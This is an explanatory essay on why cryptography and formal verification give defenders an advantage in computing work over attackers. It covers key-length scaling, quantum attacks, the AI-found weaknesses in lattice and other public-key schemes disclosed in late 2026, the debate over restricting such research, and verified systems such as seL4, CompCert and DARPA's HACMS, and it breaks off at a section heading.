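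exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

operations, where ln is the natural logarithm. The length of the key enters mainly through its cube root, so the attacker's work grows faster than any fixed power of the length but much more slowly than an exponential. Mathematicians call this sub-exponential. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits raises the exponent by about 35%, whereas doubling an AES key doubles it.

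BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that the formula rested on unproven assumptions until November 2026, when AI-generated papers from Google Research proved it without them. The proof did not make factoring faster.

To match a given AES key, an RSA key must therefore be much longer, and the disparity grows with the level of security. NIST's December 2025 draft guidance gives these equivalents, along with those for elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key method:

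| Strength in bits | AES key | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | RSA length ÷ AES length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 3,072 | 256 | 24 |
| 192 | 192 | 7,680 | 384 | 40 |
| 256 | 256 | 15,360 | 512 | 60 |

A longer key also means more computation for the defender. With ordinary multiplication, the work of decrypting an RSA message grows as the cube of the key length. Going from 128 to 256 bits of strength requires an RSA key five times as long, so decryption takes about 125 times as much computation. With AES, the same increase in strength takes only 40% more.

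In September 2026, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit RSA challenge number in ten days, using existing software he had adapted with Anthropic's Claude. The job took about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics processor), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Scaling that figure up by the formula gives about a trillion GPU-years for a 2,048-bit key.

Elliptic-curve keys are shorter because the best general attack on a well-chosen curve still takes exponential time, with about half the key length in the exponent. Goldberg tried a toy curve with numbers of about 40 bits. Computing the public key from the private one took less than a second, and recovering the private key from the public one took 25 seconds. At 256 bits the same attack would take about 10²⁶ years, while good software computes the public key in a fraction of a second.

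### Grover's algorithm

A large quantum computer would narrow even the gap for symmetric ciphers. Lov Grover's 1996 paper, *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, shows how such a machine could find one item among N in about √N steps. To search for a key, the computer gives each of the N candidates an initial amplitude of 1/√N. The square of a key's amplitude is the chance that a measurement will yield that key. Each step raises the right key's amplitude by roughly 2/√N, so about √N steps bring it close to 1. In an ordinary search, each guess adds only 1/N to the chance of success.

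Grover's method halves the effective length of a symmetric key, because it can search 2¹²⁸ keys in about 2⁶⁴ steps. A quantum computer that performed a billion steps a second would find an AES-128 key in about 460 years. If a million such computers divided the keys, each would have a millionth as many to search, but the time would fall only a thousandfold, to about half a year. The defender can restore the original margin by switching to a 256-bit key. Grover cites a proof that no quantum attack can do much better if it ignores the cipher's internal workings.

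Merkle's puzzles lose their whole advantage, because a quantum eavesdropper can search the roughly N² possibilities in about N steps. Barak and Mahmoody describe later protocols that recover part of it by forcing a quantum eavesdropper to do nearly N^(3/2) work. A different quantum algorithm would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with much less computation, which is the reason for post-quantum cryptography, a set of replacements designed to resist quantum computers.

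### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a cipher that needs no hardness assumption. The key is a random string of letters as long as the message, and the sender adds the two together letter by letter, starting again at A after Z. With A as 0 and Z as 25, the message YES and the key FRJ give DVB. An attacker who tries all 17,576 three-letter keys on DVB will find YES, but the key QHI gives NOT, and every other three-letter text also appears exactly once, so the attacker can't tell which is the real message. Even unlimited computing power and perfect algorithms would not help, because the encrypted text contains no information about the message except its length.

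The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a cipher with perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message. To send a gigabyte this way, the parties must first share a gigabyte of random key by some other secure route, and they can never reuse it. If they do, an attacker can subtract one encrypted message from the other, which removes the key and leaves the difference between the two originals. In practice, nearly everyone accepts a hardness assumption so that the key can fit in 32 bytes.

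### What happens when both sides get more computing

Suppose both sides get a thousand times as much computing power and nobody finds a better algorithm. The table shows what the defender could do with it, assuming the computation RSA requires is proportional to the cube of the key length.

| Scheme | The defender's response | Increase in the attacker's work |
|---|---|---|
| AES | Move from 128-bit to 256-bit keys, for 1.4 times the work | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
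| RSA | Move from 2,048-bit to 20,480-bit keys | about 10⁵⁶ |
| Merkle's puzzles | Send 1,000 times as many puzzles, each 1,000 times as hard | 10⁶ |

The attacker has gained a factor of only 10³, so the gap widens in every row, even for Merkle's puzzles. Barak and Mahmoody note that Merkle made this argument in 1974. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the ratio of the defender's computation to the attacker's falls as both grow.

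The defender benefits from new computing power only by using it for longer keys, though, and can't lengthen the key on a message that someone has already recorded. Every thousandfold gain in computing takes about ten bits off that message's protection. NIST tells organizations to assume that adversaries have stored intercepted messages to decrypt later. If a cipher will be safe only until the end of 2050, nobody should use it after 2040 for data that must stay secret for ten years.

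### Schneier's objection

Schneier (2010), in *The Failure of Cryptography to Secure Modern Networks*, argues that the mathematical advantage of longer keys matters less than people think. Cryptography was a tool for protecting messages in transit, where the parties can create a key at the start of a call and destroy it at the end. The key for stored data, however, must last as long as the data. People once kept such keys in their heads, but computers now use most data without anyone present, so the keys have to be stored on the same network as the data. His example is a shop's database of credit card numbers, which the website consults millions of times a day. If the website holds the key, anyone who takes over the website can read the card numbers even if they are encrypted.

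Attackers look for ways around strong encryption. When the FBI wanted to read a suspected Mafia boss's encrypted email, it installed a device on his computer to record his keystrokes instead of attacking the encryption program, PGP. After leaked documents revealed in 2013 that American intelligence was investing in "groundbreaking" codebreaking, Schneier (2013), in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*, still expected the mathematics to remain the most secure part of any encryption system. He worried more about software bugs, bad passwords and companies that hand over keys. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), an attacker who faces strong encryption is likely to steal the message before the sender encrypts it or after the receiver decrypts it.

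Even within the cryptography, the weakest part sets the limit. NIST points out that a 256-bit AES key gives only 128 bits of protection if it is sent using a scheme with 128 bits of strength. Keys also need good random numbers. If a faulty generator can produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, an attacker who makes 10¹⁸ guesses a second can try them all in about a millionth of a second, however long the keys are.

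An attack therefore costs as much as the cheaper of breaking the cipher and bypassing it. Once bypassing it is cheaper, a longer key doesn't make the attack more expensive. If planting a keystroke recorder costs $100,000, reading the target's email costs $100,000 whether the key is 128 or 256 bits long.

Cryptography still prevents some forms of mass surveillance, as Schneier agrees. Without encryption, an eavesdropper on a single cable can read everyone's messages with almost the same effort as reading one person's. With encryption, someone who wants a million people's messages has to break into a million devices, or into the few servers that hold the messages or the keys.

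## What cryptography's hardness rests on, and what AI has done to it

Longer keys help only while nobody knows a much better attack, and cryptographers can't prove that none exists. They trust a cipher because skilled people have tried for years to break it and failed. In 2026 AI systems also began looking for attacks, and by December they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

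### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, which is still an open question. If P equaled NP, a fast program could find any answer that a fast program can check. Anyone can check a proposed input to a function by running the function, so a fast program could reverse any function that is easy to compute.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that encryption is safe, because it would establish only the *worst-case hardness* of NP-complete problems. This means that every fast program fails on some inputs, perhaps only one in a trillion. Cryptography needs *average-case hardness*, where every fast program fails on nearly all the inputs a defender generates.

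Merkle and Martin Hellman ran into this difference with an encryption scheme they published in 1978. It relied on a version of the bag-packing problem, which is NP-complete. Adi Shamir broke it in 1982, because the cases the scheme generated were much easier than the hardest ones. Factoring also has many easy cases, since half of all whole numbers are even. RSA avoids them by having its users multiply two large primes.

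The defender must also be able to generate hard problems together with their solutions. For example, someone who multiplies two primes already knows the factors of the product. A defender who found a hard problem without its solution would have no easier way to solve it than an attacker.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that are consistent with what mathematicians can prove. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) uses them to explain what people would lose if AI broke public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret over a public channel.

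| World | What is true there | What cryptography remains |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Any answer that is easy to check is easy to find | Only methods that need no hardness assumption, such as the one-time pad |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but nobody can readily generate them | The same |
| Pessiland | People can generate hard problems, but not together with their solutions | The same |
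| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Symmetric ciphers and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Everything in use today |

The real world looks like Cryptomania, but it may be any of the five. According to AI Frontiers, most experts doubt that it is one of the first three, because almost any thorough way of scrambling data seems hard to reverse. There are so many candidates for one-way functions that a single trick is unlikely to defeat them all. Public-key encryption needs problems with much more mathematical structure, and only a few suitable ones are known. Schneier once wrote that he could imagine aliens who knew enough number theory to break all public-key cryptography, but not symmetric ciphers, which are messier and easier to make more complex.

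In Minicrypt, people could still encrypt their disks, sign software updates and use cryptocurrencies. But two strangers could no longer set up a private conversation over the internet with anything like today's security. Their best option might be Merkle's puzzles, which give only a quadratic gap. Users of a messaging app would have to exchange keys in person, perhaps by scanning a code on each other's phones.

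Websites would need a trusted intermediary that shares a secret key with each user and each site, much as a phone company shares one with every SIM card. The intermediary could read everyone's traffic, and a government could order it to. AI Frontiers suggests dividing the job among five providers in different countries, so that reconstructing a key would require any three of them. An attacker would then have to hack, bribe or subpoena three companies. That may be difficult, but the barrier would be closer to Schneier's border guards than to a mathematical one, because adding a bit to the key would no longer double the difficulty.

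### When a better algorithm removes the gap

More computing lets an attacker take more steps, while a better algorithm reduces the number of steps the attack needs. If a defender wants an attack to take 2¹²⁸ steps and the best attack on a k-bit key takes 2^k, a 128-bit key is enough. Against an attack like Grover's, which takes 2^(k/2) steps, the key must be 256 bits long. If a new attack takes only k³ steps, the key would have to be about 7 trillion bits long, nearly a terabyte, and the defender would have to compute with a key of that size.

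Peter Shor made a discovery of the second kind in 1994. RSA had been public for 17 years, and the best known methods for factoring its keys took sub-exponential time. Shor showed that a large quantum computer using ordinary multiplication could factor a key in time that grows roughly as the cube of the key's length. The owner's work grows at the same rate, so a key ten times longer multiplies both sides' work by about a thousand and gains the defender almost nothing. Shor's method also defeats elliptic-curve cryptography. No existing quantum computer is large enough to run the method against real keys, but its discovery prompted the search for post-quantum cryptography.

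SIKE, one of the schemes that came out of that search, proved breakable on an ordinary computer. It relied on isogenies, a kind of map between elliptic curves, and offered unusually short keys. The best known attacks took exponential time, even with a quantum computer, and SIKE had survived several rounds of NIST's competition to choose new standards. In the summer of 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack broke the largest version, designed to be as strong as AES-256, in less than a day. Some of the pure mathematics it used had been published in 1997.

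A mathematical belief can also turn out to be false without affecting anyone's security. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. According to ETH, every method of solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from this conjecture. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that ETH is false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that there was a simpler proof by late November.

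Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's method saves time in practice. The version with the best bound simply runs an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. To judge a new attack, a defender therefore has to know how much computation it takes at the key sizes people use, as well as how that amount grows with key size.

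### Why AI is suited to breaking ciphers

An attack on a cipher, like a software exploit, is easy to score and so suits reinforcement learning. Developers can also weaken a cipher by any amount to make practice problems at every level of difficulty. AI Frontiers adds that people have scrutinized some schemes less than the schemes' age suggests. The main archive for cryptography research received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which implies a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps only a few hundred in any branch of post-quantum cryptography. AI models can follow up the leads that those researchers had no time for.

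By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on a simplified version of AES and on a post-quantum scheme that NIST was evaluating. In August, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, a post-quantum scheme that had survived for nearly 50 years. Preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below the level NIST requires. That is much less serious than the attack that broke SIKE, because a scheme can fall below NIST's level and still take far too much computation to break.

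### Harvest now, decrypt later

Attackers can store intercepted messages until someone breaks the encryption, a strategy security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". They need little more than disk space to do it. In 2023, the NSA, NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a warning about data that must stay secret for a long time, according to CSIAC, a US Defense Department information center. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that, according to the NSA, US adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

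The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for whether a defender is already late in changing encryption. If the years the data must stay secret plus the years the switch will take exceed the years until the encryption is broken, the attacker will be able to read some data that still matters. A hospital that needs five years to switch and must keep records private for 25 is exposed to any break in the next 30 years.

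The warnings usually mention quantum computers, but a new algorithm that runs on ordinary machines would expose stored messages just as much. Replacing digital signatures is less urgent, because a forger who learns to fake a signature in 2040 can't use it to get a false software update accepted in 2026. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) points out that organizations have therefore mostly replaced their methods for agreeing on keys before their signatures.

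### Lattices and the new standards

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two most prominent are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a key, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM.

One lattice problem is to solve a long list of linear equations in several hundred unknowns after each right-hand side has been changed by a small random amount. Elimination, the method taught in school, would easily solve the original equations, but here it magnifies the errors until the answer is lost. Nobody knows a fast method that avoids this at the sizes cryptographers use.

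Lattices also offer unusual evidence that random cases of a problem are hard. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that anyone who could solve random cases of one lattice problem could also solve the hardest cases of a related one. Later researchers proved similar results for noisy equations. These results remove the danger that the cases a scheme generates might be unusually easy, which is what defeated Merkle and Hellman. They do not prove that the hardest cases are hard, and the guarantee is too loose to give much assurance about keys of practical size.

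ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep keys short by using *structured* lattices, in which a fixed pattern generates many equations from a few numbers. The smallest ML-KEM public key is 800 bytes, compared with about 9,600 for FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme of similar strength. Cryptographers had long worried that an attacker could also exploit the pattern.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published AI-discovered results showing that, in theory, an attacker can. It had shared them two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent panel of cryptographers. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices of dimension n. For lattices with a fixed number of structured components, the algorithm takes roughly n^(log n) steps, which is quasi-polynomial growth.

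Ignoring constant factors, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the attacker's work from about 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹, whereas exponential growth would raise it to 2²⁰⁰. Enlarging the structure therefore adds much less protection against a quantum attacker than cryptographers had believed.

The constant factors, however, are enormous. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Designers chose that version to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which has 2¹²⁸ possible keys to search. The older attacks on ML-KEM therefore still take far fewer operations, and even they are far from practical. Stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA also add more components of dimension 256 rather than enlarging each one, and the new algorithm has an advantage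 only when the components grow.

Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence for their security. Other recent work has used the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis to make theoretical attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers slightly faster.

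Experts disagree less about what to do than the headlines suggested. Ryan advises organizations that already use ML-KEM to leave it alone for now, because a mistake in a hurried change is more likely to expose their data. CIRG tells those still on older encryption to keep migrating, because a quantum computer could break RSA or elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and Anthropic has said it is somewhat less confident in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run.

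Claimed algorithms for lattice problems sometimes fail. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes one that caused alarm until August 2026, when Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that no repair to its analysis could make Simon's algorithm work.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Rumors of a more serious discovery circulated before the lattice papers appeared. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, writes that the announcement of CIRG's existence fed the speculation. When the papers did not threaten any system in use, she concluded that people were "largely fine" and should have waited for the facts.

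On December 2, two days after the papers came out, the NSA urged the operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It revealed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but called the danger significant when combined with that of quantum computers.

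*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the warning to the lattice papers. That would have been puzzling, since the NSA was telling people to adopt the standards those papers concerned. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) cleared this up on December 5, explaining that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. These weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, and the companies had promptly reported them to the US government.

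The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They also did not say whether both had found the same weaknesses, or how much easier an attack had become.

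The affected algorithms are probably public-key ones. Post-quantum standards replace public-key schemes and leave symmetric ciphers such as AES in place, and the NSA's first instruction was to inventory public-key algorithms. Without a figure for how much computation an attack takes, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses resemble the one in SIKE, which broke the scheme, or the one in structured lattices, which is so far theoretical.

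The discovery has some outside confirmation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing from the NSA, said the discovery concerned other algorithms in current use. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. On December 3, NIST (2026) also expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, but it was responding to Anthropic's published research. The public assurance that the standards are safe from the undisclosed weaknesses therefore comes mainly from the companies and the British agency.

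Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. They brought this forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Otto and ABC News give the other main dates:

| Who must switch, or plans to | Date |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new US national security systems | January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
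| Google | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030 (previously 2035) |
| US and British organizations generally | Start of 2031 |

### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found the modern theory of cryptography, wants the research to continue. She supports care in publishing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust ciphers that have survived attacks, so fewer attacks would give them less reason for trust. She also doubts that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop, others may find the same weaknesses and tell nobody. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without that financial interest accept the same principle.

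The argument for restricting research starts from how slowly defenders can move. Every adversary can use an attack the day it becomes public, while NIST estimates that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to come into general use. Restricting research might also delay the discovery of an attack, which is the only way to protect messages that attackers have already stored, since switching to a new cipher comes too late for them. Many secrets lose their value with age, so a break in 2040 would do less harm to a message from 2026 than a break in 2027 would.

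The value of a delay depends on how likely others are to rediscover the same weaknesses, which Rescorla and his critics debated for software flaws. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. If they found the same ones, anyone with a comparable model will probably find them soon, and a pause by American companies would gain little time. If they found different ones, there may be many more to find, and each company that held back would keep more of them from becoming known for a while.

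Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to keep testing but limit access to the findings. They have also tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They cite Goldwasser to defend the testing.

Secrecy also has dangers. AI Frontiers notes that intelligence agencies that broke a cipher have tended to keep quiet and exploit it, and warns that a government might swear an AI company to secrecy. In December the NSA instead urged everyone to switch, although the public still can't check what it has learned. CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent attacking each one. These reports would help defenders choose replacements, but a complete list would also reveal by omission which systems had failed.

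### A narrower gap, or one that was never there

*‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, expects AI to break some of the mathematics that secures the internet and regards the December scare as only the start. On this view, AI is destroying an advantage that defenders had. Anthropic and OpenAI say instead that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Defenders never had as large an advantage as they thought, and AI exposed the error while they could still respond.

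Both accounts are partly right, because a work factor depends on what attackers know. The mathematics did not change in 2026, but an attack doesn't reduce an attacker's work until someone finds it. AI has made messages recorded in 2020 under one of the weak algorithms less secure, unless an adversary already knew the weakness, but it has probably improved security for messages sent in 2028, provided that the sender switches algorithms in time and the new one resists attack. The lattice papers come closest to a pure gain for defenders, because they changed what cryptographers expect from larger structured lattices without making any system in use easier to attack.

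Over decades, security depends on how often ciphers break and how quickly people replace them. If a typical public-key scheme lasts 30 years before someone breaks it, and replacing it takes ten, its users are exposed for a quarter of the time. If AI shortens the scheme's life to five years and replacement still takes ten, they are exposed for two thirds of the time. AI Frontiers warns that frequent breaks could make public-key encryption useless in practice, even if secure schemes exist. If schemes last five years but replacement takes only one, exposure falls to a sixth, which is why CIRG wants systems that let people change algorithms quickly.

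CIRG also recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, they paired it with an elliptic-curve scheme, so the traffic stayed protected when researchers broke SIKE three years later. But an AI system that is good at mathematics in general might break both schemes, and no one yet knows how likely that is.

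## Formal verification: proving that a program has no bug of a given kind

Formal verification uses machine-checked proofs to show that a program has no bug of a given kind. If a proof is valid, no amount of computing will help an attacker find a bug that it rules out. The security of a cipher, by contrast, depends on a hard problem that someone may find a fast way to solve.

To get this guarantee, the defender has to find a proof. The guarantee covers only what was proved, and that limit has turned out to be the main weakness of verified software.

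### From program to proof

Verification has four steps:

1. Model the program by defining mathematically what each instruction does, including what happens when a number is too large to store.
2. Write the specification, a precise statement of what the program should do.
3. Find a proof that every possible run of the modeled program meets the specification.
4. Have a small program, called a checker, confirm every step of the proof.

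Binary search makes a good small example. It finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. If the remaining entries run from position low to position high, the obvious formula for the middle is

mid = (low + high) / 2

rounded down. The specification is that whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, mid lies between low and high. For ideal integers the proof is short. The sum low + high is at least twice low and at most twice high, so half of it lies between the two.

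But computers store integers in a fixed number of bits. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion, their sum is too large. On typical hardware it wraps around to −794,967,296, which makes mid −397,483,648, a position far outside the list. An attacker who can supply a long enough list might use this to make the program access memory it shouldn't.

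Ordinary testing would probably miss the bug, because it appears only in lists with more than a billion entries. Testing every pair of positions would mean trying about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ of them, which would take 73 years at a billion pairs a second. But anyone who attempts the proof with machine integers gets stuck immediately, because nothing guarantees that low + high will fit. The repair is

mid = low + (high − low) / 2

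The difference high − low is between 0 and high, so it fits. Half of it is between 0 and high − low, so adding low gives a number between low and high, which also fits. This argument covers all 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs and also works for 64-bit integers.

The first proof contained no mistake, but it assumed integers of unlimited size, which the machine running the program doesn't have. The specification also doesn't require speed. A program that always sets mid equal to low would satisfy it and still search correctly, but it might examine a billion entries one at a time instead of about 30. A defender worried about attackers slowing the system down has to add a speed requirement.

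### Why checking is easier than finding

In a formal proof, every line is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules. One rule might be that adding the same number to both sides of an inequality preserves it. The checker compares each line with the rules, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof, unless a single line stands for a long calculation.

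Finding a proof requires a search. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding one that proves a given theorem. People rely on insight and on software that fills in routine steps, and AI systems have also begun to write proofs.

Because checking is mechanical, nobody has to trust whoever found the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, describe how this works in Coq, a widely used program for writing and checking proofs. Users build proofs with helper programs called tactics, which can work in any way. Coq's small central checker, the kernel, then examines the finished proof, so a faulty tactic can waste the user's time but can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

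The kernel and the programs that speed it up have, on average, about one critical bug a year. One bug let users prove a falsehood by defining a data type with more than 255 cases. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that a developer would trigger such a bug by accident and that code review and testing would both miss it. Someone who wanted to cheat might trigger one on purpose.

### Why Rice's theorem does not forbid this

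Rice's theorem (1953) seems to rule out verification. It shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To see why, suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. We could then take any calculation that deletes nothing and add a final instruction to delete a file. The new program deletes a file if and only if the calculation finishes, so the tool could tell whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

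The theorem rules out a tool that gives a correct answer for every program. Verification tools avoid the problem by sometimes returning no answer or requiring human help. Programmers can also write programs that the tools can verify. If the proof fails for one midpoint formula, for example, they can use another.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) therefore advises developers to write code and proof together instead of trying to verify existing code. Developers who know they will need a proof choose constructions that are easy to reason about. Some go further and use a language that deliberately can't express every possible computation. Much of the flight software in HACMS, a research program run by the US military agency DARPA, was written in one such language, Ivory.

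### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the machine, so a single bug in it can give an attacker that same control. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much as they could into ordinary programs with fewer privileges, which left about 10,000 lines of C code in the kernel.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* how they proved the seL4 microkernel correct. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do in response to each request, a more detailed design, and the C code. They then proved that the design can do only what the specification allows, and that the code can do only what the design allows.

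Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took 20.5, of which nine went into general tools that others can reuse. By 2014 the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of C. The team estimated that proving a second kernel of this kind would take six person-years.

Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, students and other early users had found 16 defects in it. The proof exposed another 144, so early use had found only a tenth of the defects counted. Most of the 144 were simple, such as typing errors, misreadings of the design, or code that someone had forgotten to update. In one, the hardware used the value 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but the code checked for zero.

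The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code, despite continued testing and use, since the team completed the proof in 2009. The project is reporting on its own work, but it also acknowledges defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel over the same period, so a lack of searching is a less likely explanation for the verified code's clean record.

Later proofs took less effort because the team could work mostly with the abstract specification. Proving that programs can't alter data without permission took about seven person-months. Another two person-years went into showing that the machine code matches the C code, so that users no longer have to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the machine-code proof for two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V.

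Changing a verified program can require a lot of new proof work. Klein and colleagues found that a small optimization that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but required about a person-year of new proof work, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. If proofs take this much work, defenders could fully verify only small programs that change slowly.

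Fisher and colleagues collected figures for other verified systems:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13, without the general tools |
| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC, for authenticating messages | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not given |
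| RockSalt, a checker for a browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 |

### CompCert and the Csmith tests

A proof about C code is worth little if the compiler translates the code wrongly. Xavier Leroy, at the French institute INRIA, built a C compiler called CompCert and proved it correct in about three person-years. The proof shows that if CompCert compiles a program successfully, the resulting machine instructions behave as the source code specifies. This holds only if the program avoids what C calls undefined behavior, such as overflowing a signed integer.

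CompCert took much less work than seL4. Fisher and colleagues attribute this partly to its specification, because it is easier to say that two versions of a program must behave the same than to say what a kernel should do. A compiler also works in separate stages, so its proof can be split up by stage, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. Code compiled with CompCert runs about 12% slower than code compiled with GCC, a popular compiler, at GCC's second optimization level.

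Yang, Chen and colleagues independently tested CompCert in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler had almost certainly compiled the program incorrectly.

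Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. But six of CompCert's mistranslations came from its front end, which reads the source code and had not yet been proved correct. Two other bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor.

Testing that used about six years of processor time found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages. This is strong evidence, because the same method found bugs in those stages of every other compiler. However, Csmith's programs left out some features of C, including floating-point numbers and recursion. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to more of the front end.

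### HACMS: verified software against human attackers

DARPA used HACMS to test whether verified software would also withstand skilled attack. A red team of attackers had six weeks at a time to break into a vehicle remotely, with all the source code and design documents. When HACMS began, the team took over a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

The defenders then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the software never misuses memory, that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The red team failed to break in during the next six weeks.

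In later, harder trials, engineers put an unverified camera program on the quadcopter and used seL4 to isolate it from critical software. They set up a full-size Boeing helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, in a similar way. They then gave the red team complete control of the unverified part. The attackers destroyed the quadcopter's camera program in mid-flight, but they could not reach the other software or disturb the flight. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team repeated the attack on the helicopter while it was flying with two test pilots aboard.

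DARPA writes that nobody has yet hacked the system. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the defenders with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important attacks, but it also records vulnerabilities that remained at the end. The red team got an aircraft to leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. It also made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, which was possible because the developers had modeled its braking poorly.

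Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the program had decided not to cover. The two accounts are compatible because DARPA describes attempts to seize control, while Draper also counts failures that the proofs did not cover.

### Verified cryptography and the libcrux faults

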